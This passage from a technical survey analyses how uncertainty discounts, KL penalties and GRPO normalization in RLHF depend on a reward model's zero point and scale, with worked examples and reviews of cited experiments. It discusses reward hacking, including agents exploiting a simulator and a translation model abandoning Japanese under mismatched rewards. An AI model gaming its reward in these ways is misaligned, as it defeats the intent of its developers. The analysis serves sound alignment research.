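The derivative of J with respect to U is −λμ/(1 + λU)², which is negative when μ is positive and positive when μ is negative. So the rule penalizes uncertainty in the first case and rewards it in the second. Take two actions with the same mean, and let λ be 1:

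| Mean of both actions | Certain action (U = 0) | Uncertain action (U = 1) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Certain |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | Uncertain |

Going from the first row to the last only means subtracting 2 from both means, a change that preference data can't detect.

Singha states in one proposition that J is never negative if μ isn't, and in another that J falls as uncertainty rises if μ is positive. Singha then concludes that the rule penalizes uncertain actions "regardless of the magnitude" of μ. This holds for a positive μ of any size, but not for a negative μ. Singha also proves that learning converges when each reward is multiplied by a reliability weight. The proof works for rewards of either sign, but convergence doesn't imply caution, because the weight also shrinks negative rewards in uncertain states.

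A shift can change which action scores highest even when every mean stays positive. Suppose one action has a mean of 3 and a U of 1, and another has a mean of 1.5 and a U of 0.1. With λ at 1, the first scores 1.5 and the second 1.36. If 10 is added to both means, the first scores 6.5 and the second 10.5, because the discount removes a fraction of the whole mean, including the added 10.

The rule also depends on the unit of reward. Doubling the rewards doubles both μ and U, and the second action then scores higher, 2.5 to 2. In general, multiplying the rewards by a has the same effect on choices as multiplying λ by a, as under the variance rule.

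The bonus for uncertainty makes sense if the rule is read as a way of estimating the reward. Singha compares the discount to a Wiener filter, which multiplies a noisy signal by the signal's share of the total variation. The section on utility theory used the same factor to move a noisy score toward a prior mean. Multiplying the score by this factor assumes a prior mean of 0, and someone who believes that a typical action is worth 0 should revise an uncertain score of −1 upward. But estimating the reward this way is not the same as being pessimistic about it, and a learned reward's typical value may be far from 0.

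### Experiments with positive rewards

Singha tested UARD in gridworlds, where an agent starts in one corner and moves one square at a time. Reaching the goal gave a reward of +10, each visit to a "trap" square gave a misleading +4, and ordinary steps gave −0.1. The discount works as intended when the misleading rewards are positive, as they were here. In all the main experiments, λ was 2, and α and β were both 0.5.

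On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, a standard method called DQN visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes of training. UARD visited them 274 times, 93.6% fewer. Three other established methods, two of which limit how far each update can move the policy, did no better than DQN.

The mean reward per episode also fell, from 165.9 with DQN to 1.2 with UARD. Singha describes this as intentional, since an agent that avoids traps gives up their rewards. But the mean is also too low to include the reward for reaching the goal. UARD made 2.74 trap visits per episode, which earned 10.96. Singha gives a limit of 80 steps for this grid, so penalties for the other steps should total at most 7.73, and the mean should be at least 3.23 even if the agent never reached the goal. The reported mean of 1.23 would instead fit episodes of 100 steps in which the agent never reached the goal, and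 the other methods' means would fit this too. An agent that walked straight to the goal would have earned more than 8.

An experiment on a 6 × 6 grid with one trap supports the same conclusion. Ordinary Q-learning visited the trap about 16 times per episode, while UARD almost never did. UARD's true return was −4.0, the same as walking for the full 40 steps without reaching the goal, so it seems to have learned to avoid the trap but not how to reach the goal.

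The uncertainty signal was also unusually helpful, because disagreement marked the traps by construction. Singha simulated three annotators, and the noise in the third one's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere. On the small grid, removing the annotators' part of U raised trap visits from about 0 to 4, and removing the ensemble's part raised them to 9. Estimating both kinds of uncertainty without discounting the reward for them left 13.5 visits, so the discount itself reduced trap visits.

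Singha also used two simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics benchmark, Hopper and Walker2d, whose returns were again positive. On Walker2d, ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, which Singha attributes to exploiting the simulator. UARD stayed near 110, close to the 108.3 average of a separate policy trained with a penalty for jerky joint movements. Since a lower return counts as success here, it is hard to tell whether UARD detected bad rewards or just lowered all returns. A task with mostly negative rewards, such as minimizing fuel use, would be a more demanding test, but Singha doesn't report one.

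### The Sharpe ratio in a falling market

As the rewards are scaled up, the 1 in UARD's denominator matters less and J approaches μ/(λU), a mean divided by a measure of spread. Investors have ranked funds in this way since 1966, when the economist William Sharpe introduced what became the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

The numerator is called the excess return. When it is negative, a larger standard deviation brings the ratio closer to zero and so improves it. The CFA Institute's *Refining the Sharpe Ratio* (2010) describes a fund that has both a lower return and a higher volatility than its rival, and still ranks above it. These numbers show the effect:

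| | Excess return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund 1 | −5% | 10% | −0.5 | −0.005 |
| Fund 2 | −6% | 20% | −0.3 | −0.012 |

The last column uses a correction from Israelsen's *A refinement to the Sharpe ratio and information ratio* (2005). It divides the excess return by the standard deviation when the return is positive, as before, but multiplies the two when it is negative. Fund 1 now ranks first. The correction matters more when a program searches for the highest ratio, because the program would otherwise select more volatile portfolios during a downturn. *A hybrid level-based learning swarm algorithm with mutation operator* (2022) uses the correction in portfolio selection for this reason.

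Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, calls negative ratios "uninformative" and suggests using another measure instead of repairing them. Some investors square the returns to remove the minus sign, but Kidd notes that Sharpe dislikes this because it hides that the fund underperformed.

The original ranking can be defended if returns follow a normal distribution, because the ratio then ranks funds by their chance of beating the risk-free return, which is 38% for Fund 2 and 31% for Fund 1. Someone who cares only about beating that return should take more risk when the average outcome falls below it. This could be a sensible goal for an investor, but hardly for an optimizer whose threshold is a reward model's arbitrary zero point.

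Israelsen's correction carries over to UARD: divide μ by 1 + λU when μ is positive, and multiply by it when μ is negative. Uncertainty then never raises a score. The size of the penalty still depends on the zero point, however, and it vanishes when μ is 0. With λ at 1, compare an uncertain action (mean 3, U = 1) with a certain one (mean 1.6, U = 0):

| | Uncertain action | Certain action | Choice |
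|---|---|---|---|
| Original means | 1.5 | 1.6 | Certain |
| After subtracting 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Uncertain |
| After subtracting 6 | −6 | −4.4 | Certain |

Investors can measure returns relative to the risk-free return, which they could have chosen instead. Adding 2 percentage points to every return, including the risk-free one, leaves these excess returns unchanged. A multiplicative discount on a learned reward needs a similar benchmark, so that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the result.

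### The normalizing term in DPO

One candidate is the reference policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the objective of maximizing expected reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient β, for which the best policy π* is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

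r(x, y) = q(x, y) + β log Z(x), where q(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, and only the "implicit rewards" q remain.

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, add uncertainty to this derivation in two ways. The first subtracts an uncertainty u from the reward in the objective. The second, which they call an energy factor, multiplies the reward by e^(−u/τ), where the temperature τ controls the strength of the discount. Write w for the chosen response and l for the rejected one. The reward gap that goes into the Bradley-Terry formula is then:

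Subtraction: q_w − q_l + u_w − u_l

Multiplication: e^(u_w/τ)·q_w − e^(u_l/τ)·q_l + (e^(u_w/τ) − e^(u_l/τ))·β log Z(x)

The normalizing term cancels under subtraction but remains under multiplication whenever the two uncertainties differ. Houliston and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix but drop the term, saying that Z is often close to 1 in practice. If it isn't, the error can be large. With factors of 1.3 and 1.1 and a β log Z of 5, the missing term is 1 point, enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to 73%.

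Whether Z is close to 1 depends on the reward's zero point. Z increases with the constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, so exactly one constant makes Z equal to 1. Preference data don't determine the constant, so dropping the term amounts to choosing the one that makes Z equal to 1.

When Z is 1, zero is a fairly sensible baseline for the reward. A response has a positive reward if the best policy makes it more likely than the reference policy does, a negative reward if it makes it less likely, and a reward of 0 if its probability doesn't change. Moving an uncertain reward toward 0 therefore keeps the response's probability closer to its starting value, which is cautious if the reference policy is a safe default. The drawback is that a bad response with an uncertain reward also keeps more of its probability.

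Houliston and colleagues want uncertain responses to cause smaller updates, but at the start of training their loss makes these updates larger than under ordinary DPO. The gradient multiplies each response's term by e^(u/τ), which is greater than 1. The policy initially equals the reference policy, so every q is 0 and nothing offsets this factor. If both factors are 1.3, the updates become smaller than under ordinary DPO only after the gap in implicit reward passes about 1.1.

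The method handles changes in the unit of uncertainty better than UARD does. Houliston and colleagues set τ to ū / log(1 + z), where ū is the average uncertainty and z is the chosen strength. A response with average uncertainty then gets a factor of 1 + z. If every uncertainty doubles, τ doubles too, so the factors don't change.

Their experiments used GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, and a dataset of about 160,000 pairs of conversations. Five reward models supplied the uncertainties and also scored the results. These are mean scores for the trained models' responses to 500 test prompts, and to the 50 prompts whose original responses had the most uncertain rewards:

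| Method | All prompts | Most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Subtraction, z = 30% | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Multiplication, z = 10% | 0.056 | −0.069 |
| Multiplication, z = 30% | 0.099 | −0.083 |
| Multiplication, z = 50% | 0.097 | −0.222 |

Multiplication did best overall, and its gain over ordinary DPO is several times the standard error of 0.011. The negative scores don't affect training, because the loss uses the reward models' uncertainties but not their scores. However, applying the same factor directly to the scores in the right-hand column would raise them all.

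A gain of 0.1 is weak evidence that the responses improved, because the ensemble that judged them may be unreliable. Houliston and colleagues caution that it picked the preferred response only 67% of the time, gave chosen and rejected responses similar scores, and may have overfitted to the style of the dataset. One of their sample outputs suggests that the problem is serious. When asked which herbs cure cancer, a model trained with the subtraction penalty produced a garbled list of supposed remedies, and the ensemble gave it 3.1. The ensemble gave 0.6 to the answer that people had preferred, which warned against using herbs.

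### Weighting advantages instead of rewards

Another benchmark is the average score of the policy's own responses. A variant of GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the advantages unchanged, so a discount on advantages doesn't depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero.

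Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this baseline in a method called SignCert-PO. They argue that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which make training reinforce a bad response. For each response they ask how far the reward model's final layer would have to change before the sign flipped. The final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of features h, and the smallest change that flips the sign of response j's advantage has size:

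Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

Here A_j is the advantage, h̄ is the group's average feature vector and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A response's Δ_j is small if its score is close to the average or its features are unusual. The method multiplies each advantage by the weight 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε sets the strength of the discount.

Ono and colleagues set ε to a chosen quantile of the values of Δ in the current batch. If the final layer's weights double, so do all the advantages, every Δ and ε, and the discount weights stay the same. They are therefore strictly invariant to both a shift and a rescaling. (The advantages themselves still double relative to any KL penalty.)

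Multiplying an advantage by this weight moves it toward zero by a fixed amount, ε‖h_j − h̄‖. If that amount is 0.5, an advantage of 2 becomes 1.5 and an advantage of −2 becomes −1.5. The second change means that training discourages an uncertain bad response less strongly. Because Ono and colleagues let the weights go negative, an advantage of −0.3 becomes +0.2, and training makes that response more likely even though it scored below average. At a quantile of 0.4, the method reverses the update for 40% of the responses in each batch.

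SignCert-PO weakens the update on an uncertain response, whereas a pessimistic method, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward, pushes the policy away from that response. Suppose four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, so that their advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the uncertainty penalty is 1 for the last response and 0 for the others. SignCert-PO changes the last advantage to −1. Subtracting the penalty before averaging lowers the last score to −2 and the group's average to 0.75, which makes the last advantage −2.75. Adding the same constant to every reward changes neither result.

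Changing the policy less where the reward is uncertain is reasonable if the policy already behaves acceptably and the main danger is that a faulty reward would make it worse. It is less attractive if the policy sometimes produces harmful responses that the reward model only partly detects. The baseline is the average reward of the policy's current responses, so it also changes during training. If all the responses to a prompt are bad, the least bad still gets a positive advantage.

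Ono and colleagues trained models on summarizing Reddit posts and on following instructions (the AlpacaFarm benchmark), with a stronger model as judge. The table gives the share of responses that beat a reference response:

| Task and policy | No discount | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 72.0% |
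| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3% | 50.8% |

Stopping training at the right time could have achieved most of the largest gain, on Pythia 1B, without a discount. Training without one peaked at 55.8% before collapsing to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and stayed near there. That stability is useful when there is no trustworthy judge to determine when to stop. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and both methods collapsed when the penalty was very small.

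Most of the gain remained when Ono and colleagues ignored the features used to identify unusual responses and based the weights only on the size of the advantage. The Pythia 1B model still won 54.3% of the time. This simpler version moves all advantages toward zero by the same amount, so near-average scores have little or reversed influence. Measuring each response's features added about 6 percentage points to the win rate.

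Even without units, the quantile still needed tuning. On Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 20% at a quantile of 0.1 to 60% at 0.4, then fell to 53% at 0.5. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, it was highest at 0.1 and fell steadily to 54% at 0.5. Ono and colleagues chose the quantile using the judge's win rates, which a developer without such a judge couldn't do.

They also point out that their method targets only sign errors, while errors in size can cause sign errors for other responses. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, but the reward model gives the last one 7. The group's average rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so the two best responses get negative advantages when they should have positive ones. Subtracting a baseline computed from learned rewards cancels any constant added to all of them, but an error in one reward still shifts the baseline.

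## KL penalties and the choice of reward scale

Most RLHF training includes a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward as the language model moves away from the reference policy. This is a simpler form of caution than a discount for uncertainty, and it applies whether or not the reward model's estimate is uncertain. The coefficient β sets how many points of reward are subtracted per unit of divergence. Since the size of a point is partly an accident of training, a β that suits one reward model may be too large or too small for another.

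### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is:

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The previous section used the solution, π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z, without deriving it. To derive it, solve that formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substitute this into J. The reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

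The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximum. The odds between two responses are then:

π*(y₂) / π*(y₁) = (π_ref(y₂) / π_ref(y₁)) · e^((r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / β)

A constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels in the difference, even if each prompt has a different constant. Multiplying the rewards by a has the same effect as dividing β by a. For two responses with equal reference probabilities:

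| | Reward gap | β | Odds for the better response | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| After adding 10 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| After doubling | 2 | 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| After doubling, β doubled too | 2 | 2 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |

So the KL penalty is strictly invariant to shifts, but invariant to rescaling only after someone resets β.

Developers usually set β well below 1, which makes the policy more sensitive to the reward's unit. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, with a reward whose variance was 1. At β = 0.1, a 1-point lead multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Doubling the scores would raise this to e²⁰, or about 485 million. Training rarely produces shifts this large. In Ziegler and colleagues' test with a known reward, the policies were still well short of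 the optimum after 2 million samples.

Normalizing the reward to a variance of 1 removes any rescaling common to all prompts, so the same β can suit a retrained reward model. But it also makes the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt depend on the arbitrary constants described in the first section. If those constants double the standard deviation, every gap halves, which has the same effect as doubling β.

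The formula also requires the shift to apply to every response. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to continuations that lacked a period in the required place. That score doesn't change when the reward model's zero point moves. On a prompt where ordinary continuations score about −3, a continuation that breaks the rule would score about 2 points higher.

### When the sign is wrong

Negating the reward turns the optimum into π_ref·e^(−r/β). In the example above, the worse response then gets the 73% probability that the better one had. A KL penalty keeps the text fluent, as it did in the 2019 accident at OpenAI, but doesn't weaken the effect of a sign error.

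The bug described in the first section reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty while a model was learning to continue stories in a positive tone. Ziegler and colleagues report that training still held the model close to natural language, so the bug probably reversed the KL term twice, once together with the reward and once on its own. The model would then have been maximizing −r − β·KL. If each term had changed sign only once, the objective would have been −r + β·KL, which rewards moving away from natural language.

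| Objective | Optimum | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| r − β·KL | π_ref·e^(r/β) | Fluent, with high reward |
| −r − β·KL | π_ref·e^(−r/β) | Fluent, with low reward |
| r + β·KL or −r + β·KL | One response that the reference policy almost never gives | Gibberish |

The last row follows because, with a bonus for divergence, the optimal policy puts all its probability on one response y, for a bonus of −β log π_ref(y). Suppose y has 24 tokens, the length in this task, and the reference policy gives each token a probability of e⁻¹⁵. With β at 0.1, the bonus is 0.1 × 24 × 15 = 36 points. Rewards with a variance of 1 seldom differ by more than a few points, so the sign of the reward would hardly affect which response is optimal.

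An automatic check for incoherent text or an unusually large KL divergence would probably have missed this bug. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeler halt training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can halt the line by pulling a cord.

### A limit in place of a penalty

A developer can also set a fixed limit ε on the KL divergence from the reference policy and maximize expected reward over all policies within it. The set of allowed policies doesn't depend on the reward, and the allowed policy with the highest expected r also has the highest expected ar + b for any a > 0. Shifting or rescaling the reward therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the shift differs from prompt to prompt.

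The solution has the same exponential form as before, with a multiplier η in place of β. In the notation used here, *SPO* (2024), a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm, finds η by minimizing:

g(η) = ηε + η log E_ref[e^(r/η)]

Replacing r with ar + b and η with aη turns g(η) into a·g(η) + b. The minimizing η is therefore multiplied by a, the same change an engineer would have to make to β by hand. In the two-response example, a KL limit of 0.111 gives an η of 1 and odds of 2.7 to 1. Doubling the rewards raises η to 2 and leaves the odds unchanged.

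*Advanced Policies* (2020) shows that a KL penalty and a KL limit can lead to the same policy. Suppose q is the best policy under a penalty, and its divergence is δ. Any other policy with a divergence of δ or less has a penalty no larger than q's. If it also had a higher reward, it would score higher than q on the penalized objective, which contradicts q being the best. So q is also the best policy under a limit of δ. The two methods differ only in whether the penalty coefficient or the limit stays fixed when the reward changes.

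*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) replaces its KL penalty with a limit on the KL divergence because the relative scale of the reward and KL terms is arbitrary. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes a version of PPO that adjusts the penalty coefficient after each update to reach a target divergence. The starting coefficient hardly matters because the algorithm soon corrects it. However, both methods measure divergence from the latest policy rather than a fixed reference, so the policy can still drift far over many small steps.

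Ziegler and colleagues applied the same idea to the divergence from their starting model, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. They set targets of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Their rule changes β by at most 2% at a time, so if the rewards double, β needs at least 35 adjustments to double too. With one adjustment per batch, that is a small part of a run of about 2,000 batches. The method is therefore nearly invariant to reward scale, but only after this delay.

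A fixed limit for each prompt also has a drawback, because it can move the policy a lot over a tiny difference in reward. Suppose two responses differ by 0.01 points, which is probably noise. With a penalty and β = 1, the odds favor the higher-scoring response by only 1.01 to 1, so the policy barely moves. With a limit of 0.111 for that prompt, the odds are still 2.7 to 1. A limit on the average divergence across prompts is a reasonable compromise. All prompts then share one multiplier, so the policy changes most where the reward gaps are large, and multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant still has no effect. The target that Ziegler and colleagues used is an average of this kind.

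### The penalty as a worst case over rewards

A KL penalty can also be understood as protection against an adversary who changes the reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, study maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which adds the policy's entropy H(π) to its expected reward. Apart from a constant, this is a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every action the same probability. They prove that:

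E_π[r] + H(π) = min over q of E_π[r − log q]

where q can be any policy. The equation holds because the expected value of −log q is lowest when q equals π, and its value there is the entropy. The same reasoning works for any reference policy and any β:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = min over q of E_π[r − β log(q / π_ref)]

The adversary lowers the reward of responses that q makes more likely than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of the others. Eysenbach and Levine's example has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the best policy takes the better action 73% of the time. The adversary then lowers the reward of 2 by 0.38 and raises the reward of 1 by 0.62. Both actions now have a reward of 1.62, so the policy can't gain by favouring either one.

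Eysenbach and Levine also show that applying the same positive affine transformation to every reward in the adversary's set leaves the best worst-case policy unchanged, again because maxmin is invariant to such transformations. Rescaling only the training reward can still change the policy, because it changes r but leaves the adversary's adjustments, −β log(q/π_ref), at their old size. Doubling r makes these adjustments half as large relative to the reward, and the policy then takes the better action 88% of the time instead of 73%. Doubling β as well doubles the adjustments and returns the figure to 73%.

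They warn that the policy isn't robust to all the transformed sets at once. This is true if the sets include every possible shift, because the worst case is then minus infinity for every policy. But if the shifts and scales come from a finite list, raising the original worst case also raises the lowest value over the whole list, so the same policy remains the best choice. The original guarantee about how much reward it will earn no longer holds, though.

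The zero point also affects their finding, which they call somewhat surprising, that giving entropy more weight shrinks the set of rewards a policy is robust to. In their version, every reward in the set is higher than r, and more weight on entropy moves the set higher still. If we subtract the constant that turns entropy into a KL penalty, the set grows with the weight instead. So a claim that one policy is robust to more rewards than another can depend on a shift that doesn't change how either policy behaves.

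### An adversary who reweights the ensemble

The exponential formula of Hahami and colleagues, which includes the mean, the minimum and the variance rule as special cases, comes from a similar game. For each response, an adversary replaces the ensemble's distribution of scores, p, with another distribution Q and pays for the change:

V = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) } = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

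This is a variational preference of the multiplier kind. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p·e^(−r/β), which is the formula for the optimal policy with the sign of r reversed. In the earlier example, four models score response A at 4 and a fifth scores it at −1. If β is 2, the adversary raises the fifth model's weight from 20% to 75%. The expected score falls to 0.24, and adding the KL penalty of 1.41 gives a V of 1.65.

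Taking the lowest of the n scores out of the formula shows why a small β gives the minimum:

V = r_min − β log[(1/n) Σ e^(−(rᵢ − r_min)/β)]

The average inside the brackets is between 1/n and 1, so V is between r_min and r_min + β log n. When β is large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps Q close to p, so V is close to the mean. The variance rule follows because, if r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², E[e^(−r/β)] equals e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so V = μ − σ²/(2β).

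Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy. Putting V into the formula for the optimum gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y) / E_p[e^(−r(y)/β)]. Rewards appear only in the ratio r/β, so multiplying β by a compensates for multiplying every score by a. Response B below has four scores of 1.75 and one of 0.5, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability:

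| | Value of A | Value of B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, β = 2 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.12 |
| After adding 10, β = 2 | 11.65 | 11.43 | 1.12 |
| After doubling, β = 2 | 1.17 | 2.69 | 0.47 |
| After doubling, β = 4 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.12 |

Having one coefficient to reset is a practical advantage. With a separately chosen variance penalty λ, an engineer who doubles the rewards has to double β and halve λ.

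The drawback is that typical values of β make the penalty very large. A β of 0.1 implies a λ of 5, and the β of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used with PPO implies a λ of 50, a hundred times the largest λ in their experiments. Hahami and colleagues say they tie the two coefficients for simplicity, and allow the adversary's coefficient to be a multiple cβ.

The normal approximation fails when λ is large. In the ten-model example, let d be the difference between the eight high scores and the two low ones. The mean is 0.8d above the low score, and the penalty is 0.089d²/β when the variance is computed by dividing by n − 1. The approximation therefore gives the response a value below every model's score once d exceeds 9β, which is 0.9 points at β = 0.1 and 0.09 points at β = 0.01.

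They still recommend the normal approximation as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and five or ten models are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. But the exact formula never gives a value below the lowest score, which seems more important at the small values of β that developers use.

A Bayesian treatment of reward uncertainty can produce optimism rather than pessimism. The same paper derives an optimistic formula, +β log E[e^(r/β)], by treating e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging over the possible rewards. Under this formula, uncertainty raises a response's value. Negating the rewards in the pessimistic formula gives exactly the negative of the optimistic one, so a sign error turns caution into optimism, just as it turns a minimum into a maximum.

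### What GRPO's normalization cancels

GRPO converts each group's rewards to z-scores. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, points out that the advantages therefore stay the same when each group's rewards are shifted and multiplied by a positive constant, even if the shift and the constant differ between groups.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation σ removes the need to reset the KL coefficient β when the reward scale changes. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in large groups, this division has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. If the rewards double, so does the effective β, which keeps the balance between reward and KL penalty the same.

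The cost is similar to that of a fixed limit on each prompt. Take a question with two possible answers that the reference policy finds equally likely, and set β to 0.04, a default in a widely used training library. By Vojnovic and Yun's formula for large groups, the better answer ends up with a probability of 99.96% however small its lead. With an ordinary KL penalty, the same β and a lead of 0.001, its probability would be 50.6%. The effective β also shrinks as the policy settles on one answer, because σ shrinks, so the penalty is weakest when the policy has moved furthest. (The formula ignores GRPO's limits on the size of each update. It also reflects the usual GRPO penalty, which behaves more like a KL divergence measured in the opposite direction.)

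GRPO magnifies tiny penalties in the same way. In an example from *ViRA*, only one of twelve responses receives a small penalty for an extra zoom into an image. Its advantage is −3.32, however small the penalty. By comparison, a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets −1.

GRPO normalizes the reward after it has been assembled, so normalization can't correct a mismatch of units inside the reward. In the earlier example, doubling the models' scores made the variance rule rank B above A. In a group of two, the advantages of A and B therefore change from +1 and −1 to −1 and +1, and GRPO trains the policy toward B as strongly as it previously did toward A.

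Mismatched units can badly distort training when GRPO normalizes only the total reward. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more, and one model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters altogether. A separate judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. Normalizing each reward before adding them raised this to 68.8%. A variance penalty needs a similar correction before GRPO's normalization, such as dividing it by a typical standard deviation.

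In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a variant called Dr. GRPO, which still subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by response length. They object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact effect for pass-or-fail rewards and large groups. If p is the chance of a correct answer, GRPO in effect maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p. A small improvement on a question the model solves 1% of the time therefore counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time.

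Dr. GRPO is invariant to shifts but not to rescaling. This sensitivity to scale did no harm in its original setting, where a rule scored mathematical answers as 1 or 0. Because such a reward has no learned errors to exploit, Liu, Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty. Without that penalty, doubling the rewards only doubles the gradient. With a learned reward and a KL penalty, doubling the rewards again has the same effect as halving β. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that rescaling one group's advantages changes only the length of that group's reward gradient, but that this no longer holds for the full objective if the KL coefficient stays the same.

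*ViRA* instead divides by a single scale for the whole batch. This cancels any rescaling shared by all prompts and keeps small differences small relative to large ones, so a trivial extra zoom no longer counts more than a wrong answer.

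## Scoring responses against a reference

When the members of an ensemble have different zero points, the simplest repair is to pick a reference response y₀ for each prompt and replace every score with its lead over the reference, before computing any minimum or penalty:

dᵢ(y) = rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y₀)

If a constant is added to all of model i's scores for a prompt, it cancels when the reference's score is subtracted from the response's score. The minimum, the standard-deviation rule and the variance rule therefore have the same inputs as before and select the same responses.

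Subtracting the reference's score doesn't remove differences in scale between reward models, so rescaling one model can change which response has the largest minimum lead. Suppose response C leads the reference by 2 points in model 1 and 1 point in model 2, while D leads by 1.2 and 1.5. D ranks higher because its minimum lead is 1.2 and C's is 1. Doubling model 2's scores changes the leads to 2 and 2 for C and to 1.2 and 3 for D, so C ranks higher. Rescaling doesn't change whether a response beats the reference under the minimum, because that requires a positive lead in every model, and multiplying a lead by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

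### The reference's advantage

The reference leads itself by exactly 0 in every model, so it has no measured uncertainty. This gives it an advantage over every other response. Suppose model 1 scores A 1 point above B, and model 2 scores B 1 point above A:

| Reference | Leads of A | Leads of B | Choice by the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | B (0 against −1) |
| A | 0 and 0 | −1 and +1 | A (0 against −1) |

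Both rows use the same reward models, and A and B have equal mean rewards in each row. Only the reference differs, so it accounts for the different outcomes.

A reference can also affect the choice between two other responses. Suppose model 1 scores A at 3 and B at 2, and model 2 scores A at 1 and B at 2. If both models score the reference at 0, the lowest leads over it are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. If model 2 scores the reference at −2 instead, the lowest leads are 3 for A and 2 for B, so A wins. In general, the cautious rules favour responses whose scores differ between models in the same way as the reference's scores do.

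Using a single reference response also adds the error in that response's score. If a model scores y₀ 1 point too high, all its leads for that prompt are 1 point too low, which acts like a new constant. Based on the earlier estimates for the ten models' Chat scores, subtracting one reference score would replace a variance of about 3.0 from the constants with one of about 1.2 from the reference's error. Subtracting the average of 16 reference scores would leave about 0.08, if the errors are independent. Averaging would also reduce the reference's advantage, because no single response would have zero uncertainty.

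### A reference vector in a pessimistic estimator

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. They fit the weights θ̂ to comparisons, draw a confidence region around them, and value each policy under the worst weights in the region:

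V(π) = (φ_π − v)·θ̂ − f·‖φ_π − v‖

Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, v is a reference vector, and f sets the size of the region. The length ‖z‖ is √(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z), where Σ summarizes the feature differences between compared responses and λ is a small positive number. By this measure, the difference between φ_π and v is long if few of the compared responses differ in that direction.

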